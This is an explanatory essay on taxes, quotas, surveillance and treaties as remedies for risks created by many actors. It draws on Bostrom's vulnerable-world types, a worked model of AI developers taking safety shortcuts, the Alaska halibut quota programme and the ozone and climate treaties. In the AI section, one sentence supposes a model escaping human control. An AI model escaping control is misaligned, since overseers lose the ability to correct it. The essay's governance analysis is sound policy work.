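# Incentives and coercion as remedies for AI risks that many actors create together

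## How small risks taken by many actors add up, and two kinds of remedy

A many-actor harm is a large harm that comes from many actions, each of which does little damage and benefits the person or firm that takes it. Global warming is the standard example, and overfishing is an older one. One commuter driving to work does not noticeably warm the planet, and one boat does not empty a fishery, but many together can. Economists attribute this pattern to externalities, which are harms that an action causes to people other than the one who takes it. Some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) seem to have the same structure. A company that skips a safety test to release a model a month sooner gets all of the commercial gain, while the added danger falls on everyone.

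Governments can change the incentives for a risky action through taxes, liability, quotas, or treaties that give members benefits outsiders don't get. Or they can try to make the action impossible through bans, inspection and force. The choice has consequences beyond the harm itself, because a government that wants to stop every instance of an action usually has to watch the people who might take it.

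### Bostrom's "worse global warming"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether some level of technology would devastate civilization by default. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. "By default" means in the world roughly as it stands, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people act from a wide mix of motives, with self-interest prominent among them.

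In one of Bostrom's scenarios, temperatures respond to greenhouse gases several times more strongly than they really do, so the world faces 15 or 20 degrees Celsius of warming instead of about 3. Fossil fuels are also cheaper and more plentiful, clean energy is harder to develop, and geoengineering could not reverse the warming. In a worse variant, the gases build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply. Nobody in this world wants a catastrophe or could cause one alone, but people together cause one by driving, farming and cutting down trees for the usual reasons.

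Bostrom calls this a Type-2b vulnerability, a level of technology at which a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect devastates civilization. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can each cause devastation and have incentives to risk it. His example is a nuclear standoff in which whichever side strikes first survives more or less intact, so fear alone might push either government to launch. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the rare people who want it can bring it about. Both Type-2 vulnerabilities arise from ordinary motives such as money, convenience and fear of a rival, so screening out bad people does not fix either.

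Bostrom argues that moral persuasion would not achieve much either. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity, partly because most people give so little to global charity, though he allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to prevent it. Even a great moral awakening that doubled the threshold from 1 per cent to 2 would avert disaster only if the saving fell between those figures. His argument holds even if the 1 per cent guess is wrong, as long as some technologies will pay more than people are willing to give up.

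### A hundred developers and one shortcut

Suppose a hundred AI developers can each gain $10 million by taking a safety shortcut. Each shortcut adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost the developers $1 trillion, split equally among them.

The expected cost of one shortcut is 0.0001 × $1 trillion, or $100 million, ten times what it earns. But the developer that takes it bears only a hundredth of that cost, $1 million, and comes out $9 million ahead. The same holds whatever the other ninety-nine do. In millions of dollars, the expected result for one developer is:

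| | None of the others takes the shortcut | All 99 others take it |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the shortcut | +9 | −90 |
| It declines | 0 | −99 |

Each developer does $9 million better by taking the shortcut in either column, so all hundred take it. Each then gains $10 million but bears $100 million in expected losses, leaving it $90 million worse off than if none had taken the shortcut. The chance of disaster has risen by one percentage point, even though every developer judged its own interests correctly.

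If one conscientious developer declines while the rest go ahead, the added risk falls from 1.00 to 0.99 percentage points and that developer loses a net $9 million. Bostrom likewise concluded that, with Type-2b vulnerabilities in general, one actor's decision to be more careful "would do basically nothing". He noted that appeals for voluntary caution are unlikely to work when the risk-taker keeps the profit and the world bears the risk.

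Now let a regulator charge for the shortcut. If the charge is certain, anything above $9 million reverses the choice, and the developers, all declining, save themselves $90 million each. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, a developer weighs a tenth of the charge against its $9 million, and the charge has to exceed $90 million. In general a charge deters when

*p* × *F* > *g* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the shortcut, *F* is the charge, *g* is the gain and *c* is the developer's own share of the expected harm. Observation enters the problem through *p*. A regulator that sees little can compensate with larger penalties, but only up to a point. At one detection in a hundred the charge must exceed $900 million, and a fine larger than everything a company owns deters no more than the loss of everything it owns. Beyond that point the regulator has to see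 more, or else block the shortcut physically.

### From charges to force

An incentive-shifting remedy leaves the choice with the actor but changes the payoff. Such remedies include the charge in the example, damages awards, tradable quotas and benefits reserved for members of a treaty. Coercive control aims to make the forbidden action impossible, or to stop it before it happens. Most real measures fall somewhere between these two extremes. Under a tradable quota system for fishing, for instance, a quota holder may fish or sell the right to someone else, but no one may fish without a quota.

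A tax and a ban have different effects when some developers gain more from a shortcut than others. Suppose the regulator sets a Pigouvian tax of $99 million, the full expected cost that one shortcut imposes on the other developers. A developer for which the shortcut is worth $150 million will still take it and pay the tax, and the group comes out $50 million ahead. A ban would stop that developer too. The tax is therefore better when some of the risky activity is worth its risk and the regulator can estimate the cost, but it is a poor instrument when nobody can estimate the harm.

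AI makes that second requirement hard to meet. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argued that markets supply too little safety because much of it is a public good, and he raised the possibility of an "AI danger tax" on developers. He also saw difficulties with such a tax, since the same models may bring large benefits to people who never pay for them, and a tax on future harm, like a carbon tax, has to price damage that has not yet happened.

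Even a tax depends on enforcement. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this point in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, his 1968 essay on what happens to resources that anyone may use. He wrote that the arrangements that make people behave responsibly "are arrangements that create coercion, of some sort". His example is a bank robber, who treats the bank as if it were a commons. Nobody expects to stop him by appealing to his conscience. Hardin also counted taxes and parking meters as coercion. A city need not forbid drivers to park all day if it makes a long stay expensive enough. Drivers can still choose to stay, but the meter works only because somebody checks it and an unpaid fine eventually leads to a tow truck or a court.

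Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and the example of the hundred developers shows why people might agree to it. Each developer would vote for a charge that bound them all, since it would move each from a loss of $90 million to no loss, but none would pay it voluntarily. The vote makes the coercion easier to accept, but somebody still has to check that the developers comply.

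Checking compliance can mean surveillance or facility monitoring, which are very different. Surveillance here means continuous observation of what individual people do. Bostrom's extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, software classifies each wearer's movements, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. He calculated that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Facility monitoring is the observation of a limited set of sites or machines, such as fishing vessels, factories or data centres. As an example, Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored companies synthesize DNA as a service, so that laboratories need not own the machines. Facility monitoring can support a tax as easily as a ban, and either way it intrudes far less on private life than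 the necklace would.

### When a remedy can do without surveillance

Readers often remember Bostrom's paper for the Panopticon, which he proposed mainly for Type-1 vulnerabilities, where even one undetected person may be too many. For Type-2b vulnerabilities, he concluded that governments need no extra surveillance or preventive policing unless the destructive behaviour is very hard to observe. In his "worse global warming" scenario, emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, so the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and the world can tolerate a few who escape.

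That passage contains three conditions. Conduct has to be visible, because when detection is unlikely, the penalty needed to deter violations becomes too large to impose. Harm has to build up slowly enough for penalties to change behaviour before the damage is done. And a few violations have to be tolerable, because a penalty deters most people but not all. The hundred developers easily meet this last condition. If five of them ignore the charge, the added risk is 0.05 percentage points instead of 1.

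Climate change is a weaker comparison when it comes to timing. Carbon dioxide accumulates slowly, so a government that acts in the tenth year can still prevent most of the damage of the thirtieth. When each shortcut carries a chance of disaster, the disaster may come in the first week. A regulator therefore has to charge developers for a shortcut when they take it. If it waited for a disaster before seeking payment, most of the developers who took the shortcut would pay nothing, and there might be nobody left to collect.

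Bostrom gives one Type-2b case in which he thinks surveillance could matter after all. In "runaway mob", a crowd kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, so it grows and becomes harder to resist. It is sensible for each person who meets the mob to join. The mob is easy to see, but even a small one quickly becomes large if left alone, so delay and leniency are both dangerous. He suggests that if an invention, perhaps a clever financial mechanism, let criminal organizations grow in a similar way, only states with unprecedented powers of surveillance might be able to control it. The scenario is far-fetched as a forecast, but it shows that a large number of participants does not by itself make a harm easy to govern.

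Surveillance also leaves another problem unsolved. Bostrom points out that even a state that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly would have to want the rule, and so would enough other states. Suppose the hundred developers are spread over twenty countries, five in each, and every government cares only about its own five. A government that forbids the shortcut costs its developers $50 million in lost gains. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, but only a twentieth of that, $25 million, would have fallen on its own companies. So each government allows the shortcut for the same reason that every developer took it, even if it could enforce a ban perfectly within its borders.

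Bostrom's answer is a global institution able to compel every state to do its part. Governments had no such institution when they negotiated the ozone and climate treaties, so those treaties are useful evidence of how much states can achieve by agreement without one.

### Where AI fits

People who work on AI have described the problem this way for years. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early example, assumes that many companies would like to develop AI at a level of risk closer to what is best for society. If so, they face a collective action problem, which they are more likely to solve if, among other things, they trust one another and share in the gains.

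Companies now use the argument themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies a collective action problem as the main justification. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates the plans it will carry out alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow unilaterally. It adds that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

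Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks judged their own risk partly against what competitors had released. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This reasoning matches the table above, where all hundred developers could truthfully say the same and together cause a loss of $9 billion. A developer that simply wanted permission to go ahead would give the same reason, and an outsider has trouble telling whether a developer is sincere.

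Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each decision looks reasonable in isolation but the total risk may rise unnoticed. They also doubt that the added risks are always small. Accidents such as harmful medical advice become more likely as more people use a poorly protected model, so a second careless company harms more people even if the first was just as careless. And if one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second like it could double the chance that a model escapes.

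All this makes AI look like a Type-2b problem, but the small number of leading companies suggests otherwise. In *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Krueger counts only three to ten frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. With so few, each one's contribution to the total can hardly be negligible. In the worked example, five developers sharing the loss would each bear $20 million of the cost of their own shortcut, so they would turn down a $10 million gain even without a regulator. But if most of the loss fell on the public and the five together bore only a tenth of it, each one's share would drop to $2 million and the shortcut would be profitable again. This is more likely in a catastrophe, though not in extinction, which developers would not survive either.

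A reply to Krueger's post considers a much more dangerous case, in which three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and whichever succeeds first has only a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe. The chance of doom is then about 89 per cent. With two developers it would be about 86 per cent, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points, because the other two already make disaster likely. Krueger accepted the correction. A developer that believed these figures would have a strong selfish reason to stop, but it would lack assurance that the others would stop too. That is a problem of coordination more than of incentives, and a formal model of racing can separate the two. Much therefore depends on what developers believe about the danger, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

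Bostrom classed the race to build superintelligent machines as Type-2a. He suggested that a leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. This classification seems right for frontier developers, if their systems can cause a catastrophe. The much larger number of companies that build on existing models, and the still larger number of people who use them, resemble Type-2b instead, because each adds a little risk but could not cause a disaster alone.

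Frontier developers and users differ on Bostrom's three conditions. If there are five frontier developers, even one violator cannot be tolerated, so a penalty that deters four of them may not be enough. But training large models requires big data centres, which inspectors can in principle monitor. Among millions of users, a few thousand careless ones are tolerable, but it is hard to see what they do without observing people. This difference between the groups may not last. *AGI in a vulnerable world* raises the concern that individuals might gain access to far more computing power while unsafe AI remains much easier to build than safe AI. A great many people could then each cause a catastrophe through ordinary carelessness, so no violators could be tolerated, and there would be no short list of buildings to inspect.

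## The Pacific halibut fishery and individual catch quotas

Pacific halibut are large flatfish that boats off Alaska catch with baited hooks on long lines. Regulators dealt with the danger of overfishing early, and a joint Canadian and American commission has long set a scientific limit on the total catch. Until 1995, though, the limit applied only to the fleet as a whole. Officials opened the season, boats caught what they could, and officials closed the season when the catch approached the limit.

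### The race for fish

A shared catch limit rewards the boats that fish fastest. As more and better-equipped boats joined the fishery, officials had to close it sooner each year. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) reports a season of about 125 days in 1975 and about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing in a "derby" of two or three days.

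Suppose ten boats share a limit of 100,000 pounds and each catches 1,000 pounds a day. The season lasts ten days and each boat lands 10,000 pounds. Now one owner spends $8,000 on equipment that doubles the boat's daily catch. The fleet reaches the limit after about nine days, and the faster boat lands 18,182 pounds while each of the others lands 9,091. At $2 a pound, the $8,000 of equipment has brought its owner more than $16,000 in extra revenue. The other owners have the same reason to buy it, and even the last to do so takes in about $9,500 more than without it. Once all ten have the equipment, the season lasts five days, each boat lands 10,000 pounds again, and each owner is $8,000 poorer.

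Alaska's halibut season was so short that a captain who stayed in port during a storm could miss most of the year's fishing. In the race for fish, crews set more gear than they could haul back before the closure, and the abandoned hooks went on killing fish. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016) puts that loss at 1.3 million pounds of halibut in 1994. Processors received a year's supply within days and sold less than a fifth of it fresh.

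NOAA Fisheries' *Alaska Region*, a report by the federal fisheries agency, says that halibut were not overfished before the reform, although catches averaged 102 per cent of the limit in 1992–94. The catch limit had more or less protected the stock, but it could not stop boats from competing for their part of the catch.

### What individual shares changed

The council, which divides the American catch among its users, had debated restricting entry for fourteen years, as Pautzke and Oliver (1997) recount in *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program for Sablefish and Halibut Longline*. From 1995 it gave each qualifying boat owner or leaseholder a percentage of the halibut quota in a particular area. That percentage of each year's limit is the holder's allowance in pounds. In 2016, for example, 100,000 units of quota in one part of the Gulf of Alaska entitled the holder to 3,968 pounds.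 Holders can fish their allowance at any time during a season of about eight months, or sell their quota to another eligible person.

The total limit still protects the stock. Individual shares remove the reward for speed, because an owner with a 10,000-pound allowance can land 10,000 pounds whether it takes five days or fifty. In the example, the $8,000 of equipment now earns its owner nothing unless it lowers the cost of fishing. Shares also give owners a reason to protect the stock, since their allowances shrink if it declines and the limit is lowered.

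The derby ended at once. Some areas had opened for only four days a year in 1992–94, and in 1995 the season lasted 246 days. Figures from NOAA Fisheries and the council show what else changed (money is in 2010 dollars):

| | 1992–94 average | 1995 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active boats | 3,432 | 2,060 | 1,052 |
| Landings (million pounds) | 48.2 | 32.3 | 29.6 |
| Price per pound at the dock | $1.83 | $2.84 | $6.20 |
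| Total revenue (millions) | $88 | $92 | $184 |

The quotas do not explain all of this. Alaska supplies most of the world's halibut, so a one-third fall in landings would have raised the price in 1995 under any system. But buyers also got a better product, as fresh fish rose to an average of 48 per cent of production. The estimated amount of halibut lost to abandoned gear fell from 1.3 million pounds in 1994 to 0.23 million in 1995. Some of the boats that left moved to other fisheries.

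The safety record under quotas is mixed. Quotas let captains wait for better weather, and the North Pacific Fishery Management Council cites research showing that rates of death and rescue fell significantly in the first six years. But the Coast Guard also introduced new safety rules in that period, which may explain part of the decline. Fishing off Alaska remained dangerous, and 15 people died in the halibut and sablefish fleet between 2001 and 2015.

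Quotas also did not keep halibut plentiful. The catch limit fell from 58.9 million pounds in 2004 to 16 million in 2014, because fish of a given age had become smaller and fewer young fish were joining the stock. Biologists found no direct link between the quota programme and these changes, for better or worse. But under the quotas the fleet began staying within the limit every year, including the years of steep cuts.

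### Evidence from other fisheries

Halibut is one case, and people who favour quotas cite it because it went well. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham studied 11,135 fisheries worldwide between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10 per cent of its recorded maximum. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. They estimated that if every fishery had used catch shares from 1970, about 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003, compared with more than a quarter in reality.

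Selection bias may affect this comparison, because governments that introduce catch shares, such as those of New Zealand and Iceland, also tend to have good fisheries science and effective enforcement. Their fisheries might have done well anyway. Costello and his colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar fisheries and following the same fisheries over time, but neither method can rule out every difference. Their measure is also imperfect, because catches can fall when regulators are being careful. Halibut landings fell by more than 70 per cent between 2004 and 2014, largely because the catch limit fell.

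Later studies reached more cautious conclusions. Timothy Essington (2010) found that catch shares in North America made catches and other ecological indicators steadier from year to year but had much less effect on their average levels. Elisabeth Isaksen and Andries Richter (2019) used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of property rights from the reasons countries adopt them. They found that the rights help, but the benefit varies widely between countries and species.

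The evidence that shares slow the race is stronger. In *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (2017), Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith paired each of 39 American fisheries that adopted shares with a similar fishery that did not, and compared how the two spread their catch across the year, before and after the change. On average, seasons lengthened in the fisheries that adopted shares, as the ten-boat example predicts. Whether the fish recover depends more on the total catch limit, which a government can set too high with or without shares.

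### Who gained and who paid

The council gave the shares for free to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed fish in 1988–90. It based each person's share on their best five years of landings between 1984 and 1990. Crew members who had worked on those boats for years received nothing. Excluded fishermen sued and lost. The court accepted that some people would inevitably be harmed.

*The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, by Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, describes the programme's effects over its first twenty years. The first owners received their quota free and could sell it for a high price, while later entrants had to buy it. Several thousand crew jobs probably disappeared. The council had wanted owners to be on board when their quota was fished, but it let most of the original recipients hire a skipper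 instead. Hired skippers landed 13 per cent of the halibut in 1995 and 46 per cent in 2010, and the absent owner typically kept half or more of the revenue.

The council foresaw much of this and limited it. It capped how much quota one holder could own, reserved some quota for small boats and helped to finance loans for newcomers, who have held most of the halibut quota since 2009. The crew members who kept their jobs generally earned more. These benefits do not answer the complaint that the public gave a valuable asset to whoever happened to own a boat in the late 1980s. An auction would have avoided the windfall, but existing owners would have had to pay for access they already had, and the council needed the cooperation of this powerful group.

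Quotas are easier to revise than ordinary property. In American law, a fishing quota is a federal permit to harvest a quantity of fish (Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, *Fair Shares*, 2026). Regulators have amended the halibut and sablefish programme more than 70 times.

### What officials had to watch

Individual quotas require officials to know what each holder has caught, whereas a shared limit required only an estimate of the fleet's total. They track this mainly on land. When a boat comes in, its catch must be weighed and reported, and a computer system subtracts it from the holder's account. Licensed buyers separately report what they bought and paid, which makes it harder for a fisherman to hide a sale. This facility monitoring made individual quotas workable for thousands of people. Hartley and Fina report in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual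 Vessel Quotas* that, when the programme began, halibut had more participants than any other fishery with individual quotas.

Dock records do not reliably show where halibut were caught or what was thrown back at sea. A fisherman can catch halibut in one area and report it from another, and boats that fish only for halibut do not have to carry the satellite trackers that would reveal this. Enforcement officers told the council that they would like to require trackers on these boats. Quotas also give fishermen a reason to throw back less valuable fish, often dead or dying, and save their allowance for better ones. Discards of sablefish, which the same programme covers, rose after 1995. Nobody knows whether discards of large halibut also rose, because halibut boats carried no government observers until 2013. The smallest boats are still exempt, according to the council. By 2016, 58 boats had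 joined a trial that used cameras instead of observers.

Between 2005 and 2014 the Coast Guard found violations on 4 to 10 per cent of the halibut boats it boarded, and in 2015 on 17 per cent, but the fleet stayed within its catch limit. The halibut fishery comes close to meeting Bostrom's three conditions, because landings are visible, overfishing does its damage over years, and the stock can survive a few cheats. Running the system for both species cost about $5.6 million in 2015, which quota holders repay through a fee of up to 3 per cent of the value of their catch.

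Governments can monitor compliance, but so can the people who share a resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries, some of them for centuries. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, rules that users had helped write, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. The monitors were usually the users themselves or people who answered to them.

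One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishermen had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. They agreed to list the fishing spots, draw lots for them each September and move along by one spot every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The community needed no inspectors, because the man whose turn it was at a good spot had the strongest reason to object if someone else took it, and he was sure to be there early enough to catch them.

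Owners of halibut quota lose if others overfish, but most lose very little because their shares are small. Knapp (1997) reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that in November 1995 about 57 per cent of holders together owned less than 11 per cent of the quota. Someone with a tiny share of a stock spread along thousands of miles of coast has little reason or opportunity to police it.

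### Fishing beyond any one government's reach

The Alaska programme also depended on keeping outsiders away. In 1976 the United States took control of fishing within 200 miles of its coast and shut out foreign fleets, which could otherwise have caught any fish that American boats left. No government has this power on the high seas, which make up nearly two-thirds of the ocean. International bodies set quotas for some stocks there, but the country where a vessel is registered is mainly responsible for enforcing them, and owners can choose a country that enforces little.

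Vessels are also hard to follow. *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea* (2024), by Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues, compared ships found in radar images with the positions that ships broadcast. It estimated that 72 to 76 per cent of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. The images cover mostly coastal waters, so the figure is weak evidence about the high seas, and an untracked vessel may be fishing legally and reporting privately to its own government. But the study shows that satellites can find vessels whose owners do not cooperate, without watching the people on board.

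Governments have also tried to make harmful fishing less profitable. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which entered into force in September 2025, forbids members that have accepted it to subsidize illegal fishing, fishing on the unregulated high seas, and in most cases fishing for overfished stocks. Some distant fleets would lose money without public support, so withdrawing it can keep boats in port that patrols would not catch. The agreement relies on governments to report their subsidies honestly, but it does not require an international fisheries police force. It will lapse unless members adopt broader rules within four years or decide to keep it.

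### Could AI developers hold shares of a safe total?

The hundred developers in the earlier example could in theory have quotas too. If society would accept an added risk of 0.2 percentage points, a regulator could issue twenty permits, each for one shortcut that adds 0.01 points, and let developers trade them so that the permits went to the companies that valued them most. This would work in the example because every shortcut is assumed to carry the same known risk. A pound of halibut is much the same whoever lands it, but nobody can measure the danger of an AI model this way, and the combined risk of two models may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate risks.

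Compute, the computing power used to train or run models, is the most plausible substitute, because it can be counted and divided. Later proposals for international limits rely on it. But compute is an input, as fishing time was in the halibut fishery. When regulators limited that time with a short season, owners responded with more boats and better gear. Developers under a compute quota would similarly look for better algorithms. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a fixed allowance would achieve after three years what had once taken eight times as much. The regulator would have to keep cutting the total to hold capability steady.

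It is also unclear what the total should be for AI. Fish reproduce, so a fleet can take a certain quantity every year without shrinking the stock. Scientists estimate that quantity from surveys and correct their mistakes the following year. Even so, the halibut limit fell by nearly three-quarters in a decade. AI has no comparable amount of risk that can safely be taken each year. A regulator could set a total by judgement and tighten it when tests gave bad results, but if one model above the limit could cause a catastrophe, the regulator might not get a chance to correct the error.

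The more fundamental difference is that a halibut share guarantees its owner part of the catch, while a compute share would guarantee a developer only the means to compete. The developer that used its allowance fastest could still win the customers or the military advantage, so developers would still have a reason to race. To remove that reason, governments would have to divide up the gains from AI as well as the right to build it, which a tradable permit does not do.

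Trading moves quota to whoever will pay most. In fishing, that is usually whoever can catch the fish most cheaply, but in AI it might be the company that most underestimates the danger. The halibut council was able to prevent any buyer from dominating the market by capping most holdings at between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the quota, depending on the area. Caps that low would be impossible with only five frontier developers, because their average holding would be 20 per cent.

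The method of allocating permits would affect behavior before any were issued. The halibut council counted only landings up to 1990, partly because boats would otherwise have fished harder to earn a larger share. Similarly, if developers expected a government to allocate compute quotas by past use, each would have a reason to train larger models now. Counting only use before a date earlier than the announcement, or auctioning the quotas, would remove that incentive.

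## The ozone treaty and the climate agreements

The United States could divide up its halibut because it controlled the water they lived in. No government controls the atmosphere, so states that want to protect it need the agreement of others that may prefer to do nothing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost ended the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 asks every country to set its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising despite both agreements.

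*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2019) contrasts the American responses to the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. Ronald Reagan praised the Senate's unanimous approval when he ratified Montreal. George W. Bush cited a Senate vote of 95–0 when he rejected Kyoto. Because the same country responded so differently, the costs and design of the treaties probably mattered more than any general attitude to cooperation.

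### Why states leave treaties that would benefit them all

States are free not to sign a treaty, and a state that breaks one usually does not end up in court, as a company that breaks the law can. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked what a treaty can achieve if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do if it leaves or cheats. In both of his mathematical models, such treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

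Suppose each of ten identical countries gains $1 billion from every unit of emissions that any of them cuts. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2 billion dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than the $1 billion it would gain. In a treaty with *m* members, each member also takes the benefits to the others into account, so it cuts *m* units.

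If all ten join, each spends $50 billion and gains $100 billion. Now suppose one leaves. The other nine reduce their cuts to nine units each, and the one that left cuts a single unit. It still gains $82 billion and spends only $0.5 billion. The table gives a member's net gain in billions of dollars:

| Members of the treaty | If the country stays | If it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
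| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A treaty of two or three countries can hold together, but in any larger one each member does better by leaving. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds the same result in a model of this kind and calls it the "small coalition paradox". He also estimates that without a treaty, given the actual sizes of the world's economies, countries acting only in their own interest would on average charge about 12 per cent of the carbon price that would be best for the world.

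The paradox depends on the payoffs in the table, which include only the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. Governments can change these payoffs by attaching other costs or benefits to membership.

### How Montreal made joining worthwhile

The *Montreal Protocol* (Centre for International Law, 1987) sets a separate schedule for each group of chemicals. At first, rich countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. By 1992, governments had agreed that rich countries would stop almost all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

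These cuts were permanent, which mattered to the companies that would have to invent replacements. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet by Barrett, describes how a panel of industry experts and regulators advised governments on which uses of the chemicals already had alternatives. Once an alternative existed, governments could bring the phase-out forward, so a company that developed one could expect customers. CFC manufacturers were also the companies best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. As substitutes became available, a government gave up less by joining.

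The trade rules made it costly to stay out. The original version of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, gave members a year after the treaty took effect to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. A ban on products containing them, such as refrigerators, was to follow. The treaty also limits each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. But under the text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), members could not subtract exports to non-members after 1992. A member that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 to a non-member would then have consumed 100 tonnes rather than 70, so the sale used up part of its own allowance.

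Since 1990, rich countries have also paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra costs developing countries face in complying with the ozone treaty. By 2009 they had contributed more than $2.5 billion.

Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country $100 million, and its own cuts would bring it only $30 million of benefit. It would be $70 million better off staying out of the treaty. If substitutes halve the cost, that advantage falls to $20 million. If staying out would also cost it $35 million through exclusion from members' markets, it is $15 million better off joining. If the country is poor and the fund pays its $50 million of costs, it is $65 million better off joining.

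India was close to this last case. It had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted the treaty, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join. Every member of the United Nations has now done so.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that members of the ozone treaty never had to use its trade ban against a country that refused to join. Governments believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members, a problem called leakage. However, members dropped a plan to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics,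 because experts advised that customs officers could not identify such goods.

The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. Ozone loss harms every country, and replacing CFCs was cheap relative to the benefit of preventing cancers. Barrett accepts this but argues that the treaty's success looks inevitable only in hindsight.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits. The United States never ratified it, partly because it feared that production and its emissions would move to countries without limits, such as China. Russia's limit equalled its 1990 emissions, but its economy had since collapsed, and by 2005 it was emitting 29 per cent less than in 1990. It could join without making further cuts and sell its unused allowances,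 which critics called "hot air".

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but by 2005 they had risen by 25 per cent. It withdrew from the treaty with effect from 2012 and faced no penalty. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports a lecture in which Nordhaus said Kyoto failed because "there were no penalties for dropping out."

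Kyoto's negotiators agreed on a penalty for countries that stayed in and missed their limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But as Barrett shows, the country would have to impose this penalty on itself. It could insist on a generous limit for the next period to cancel the penalty in advance, or it could miss the next limit as well. The penalty was also not legally binding, because making it binding required an amendment, which any country could refuse to ratify. Other members could also suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but many would hurt themselves by doing so, because suspending a large seller, for instance, would raise the price for every buyer.

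Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled them illegal. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida oranges, to take effect less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline. The European Union, as the injured party, could carry out the punishment and had good reason to.

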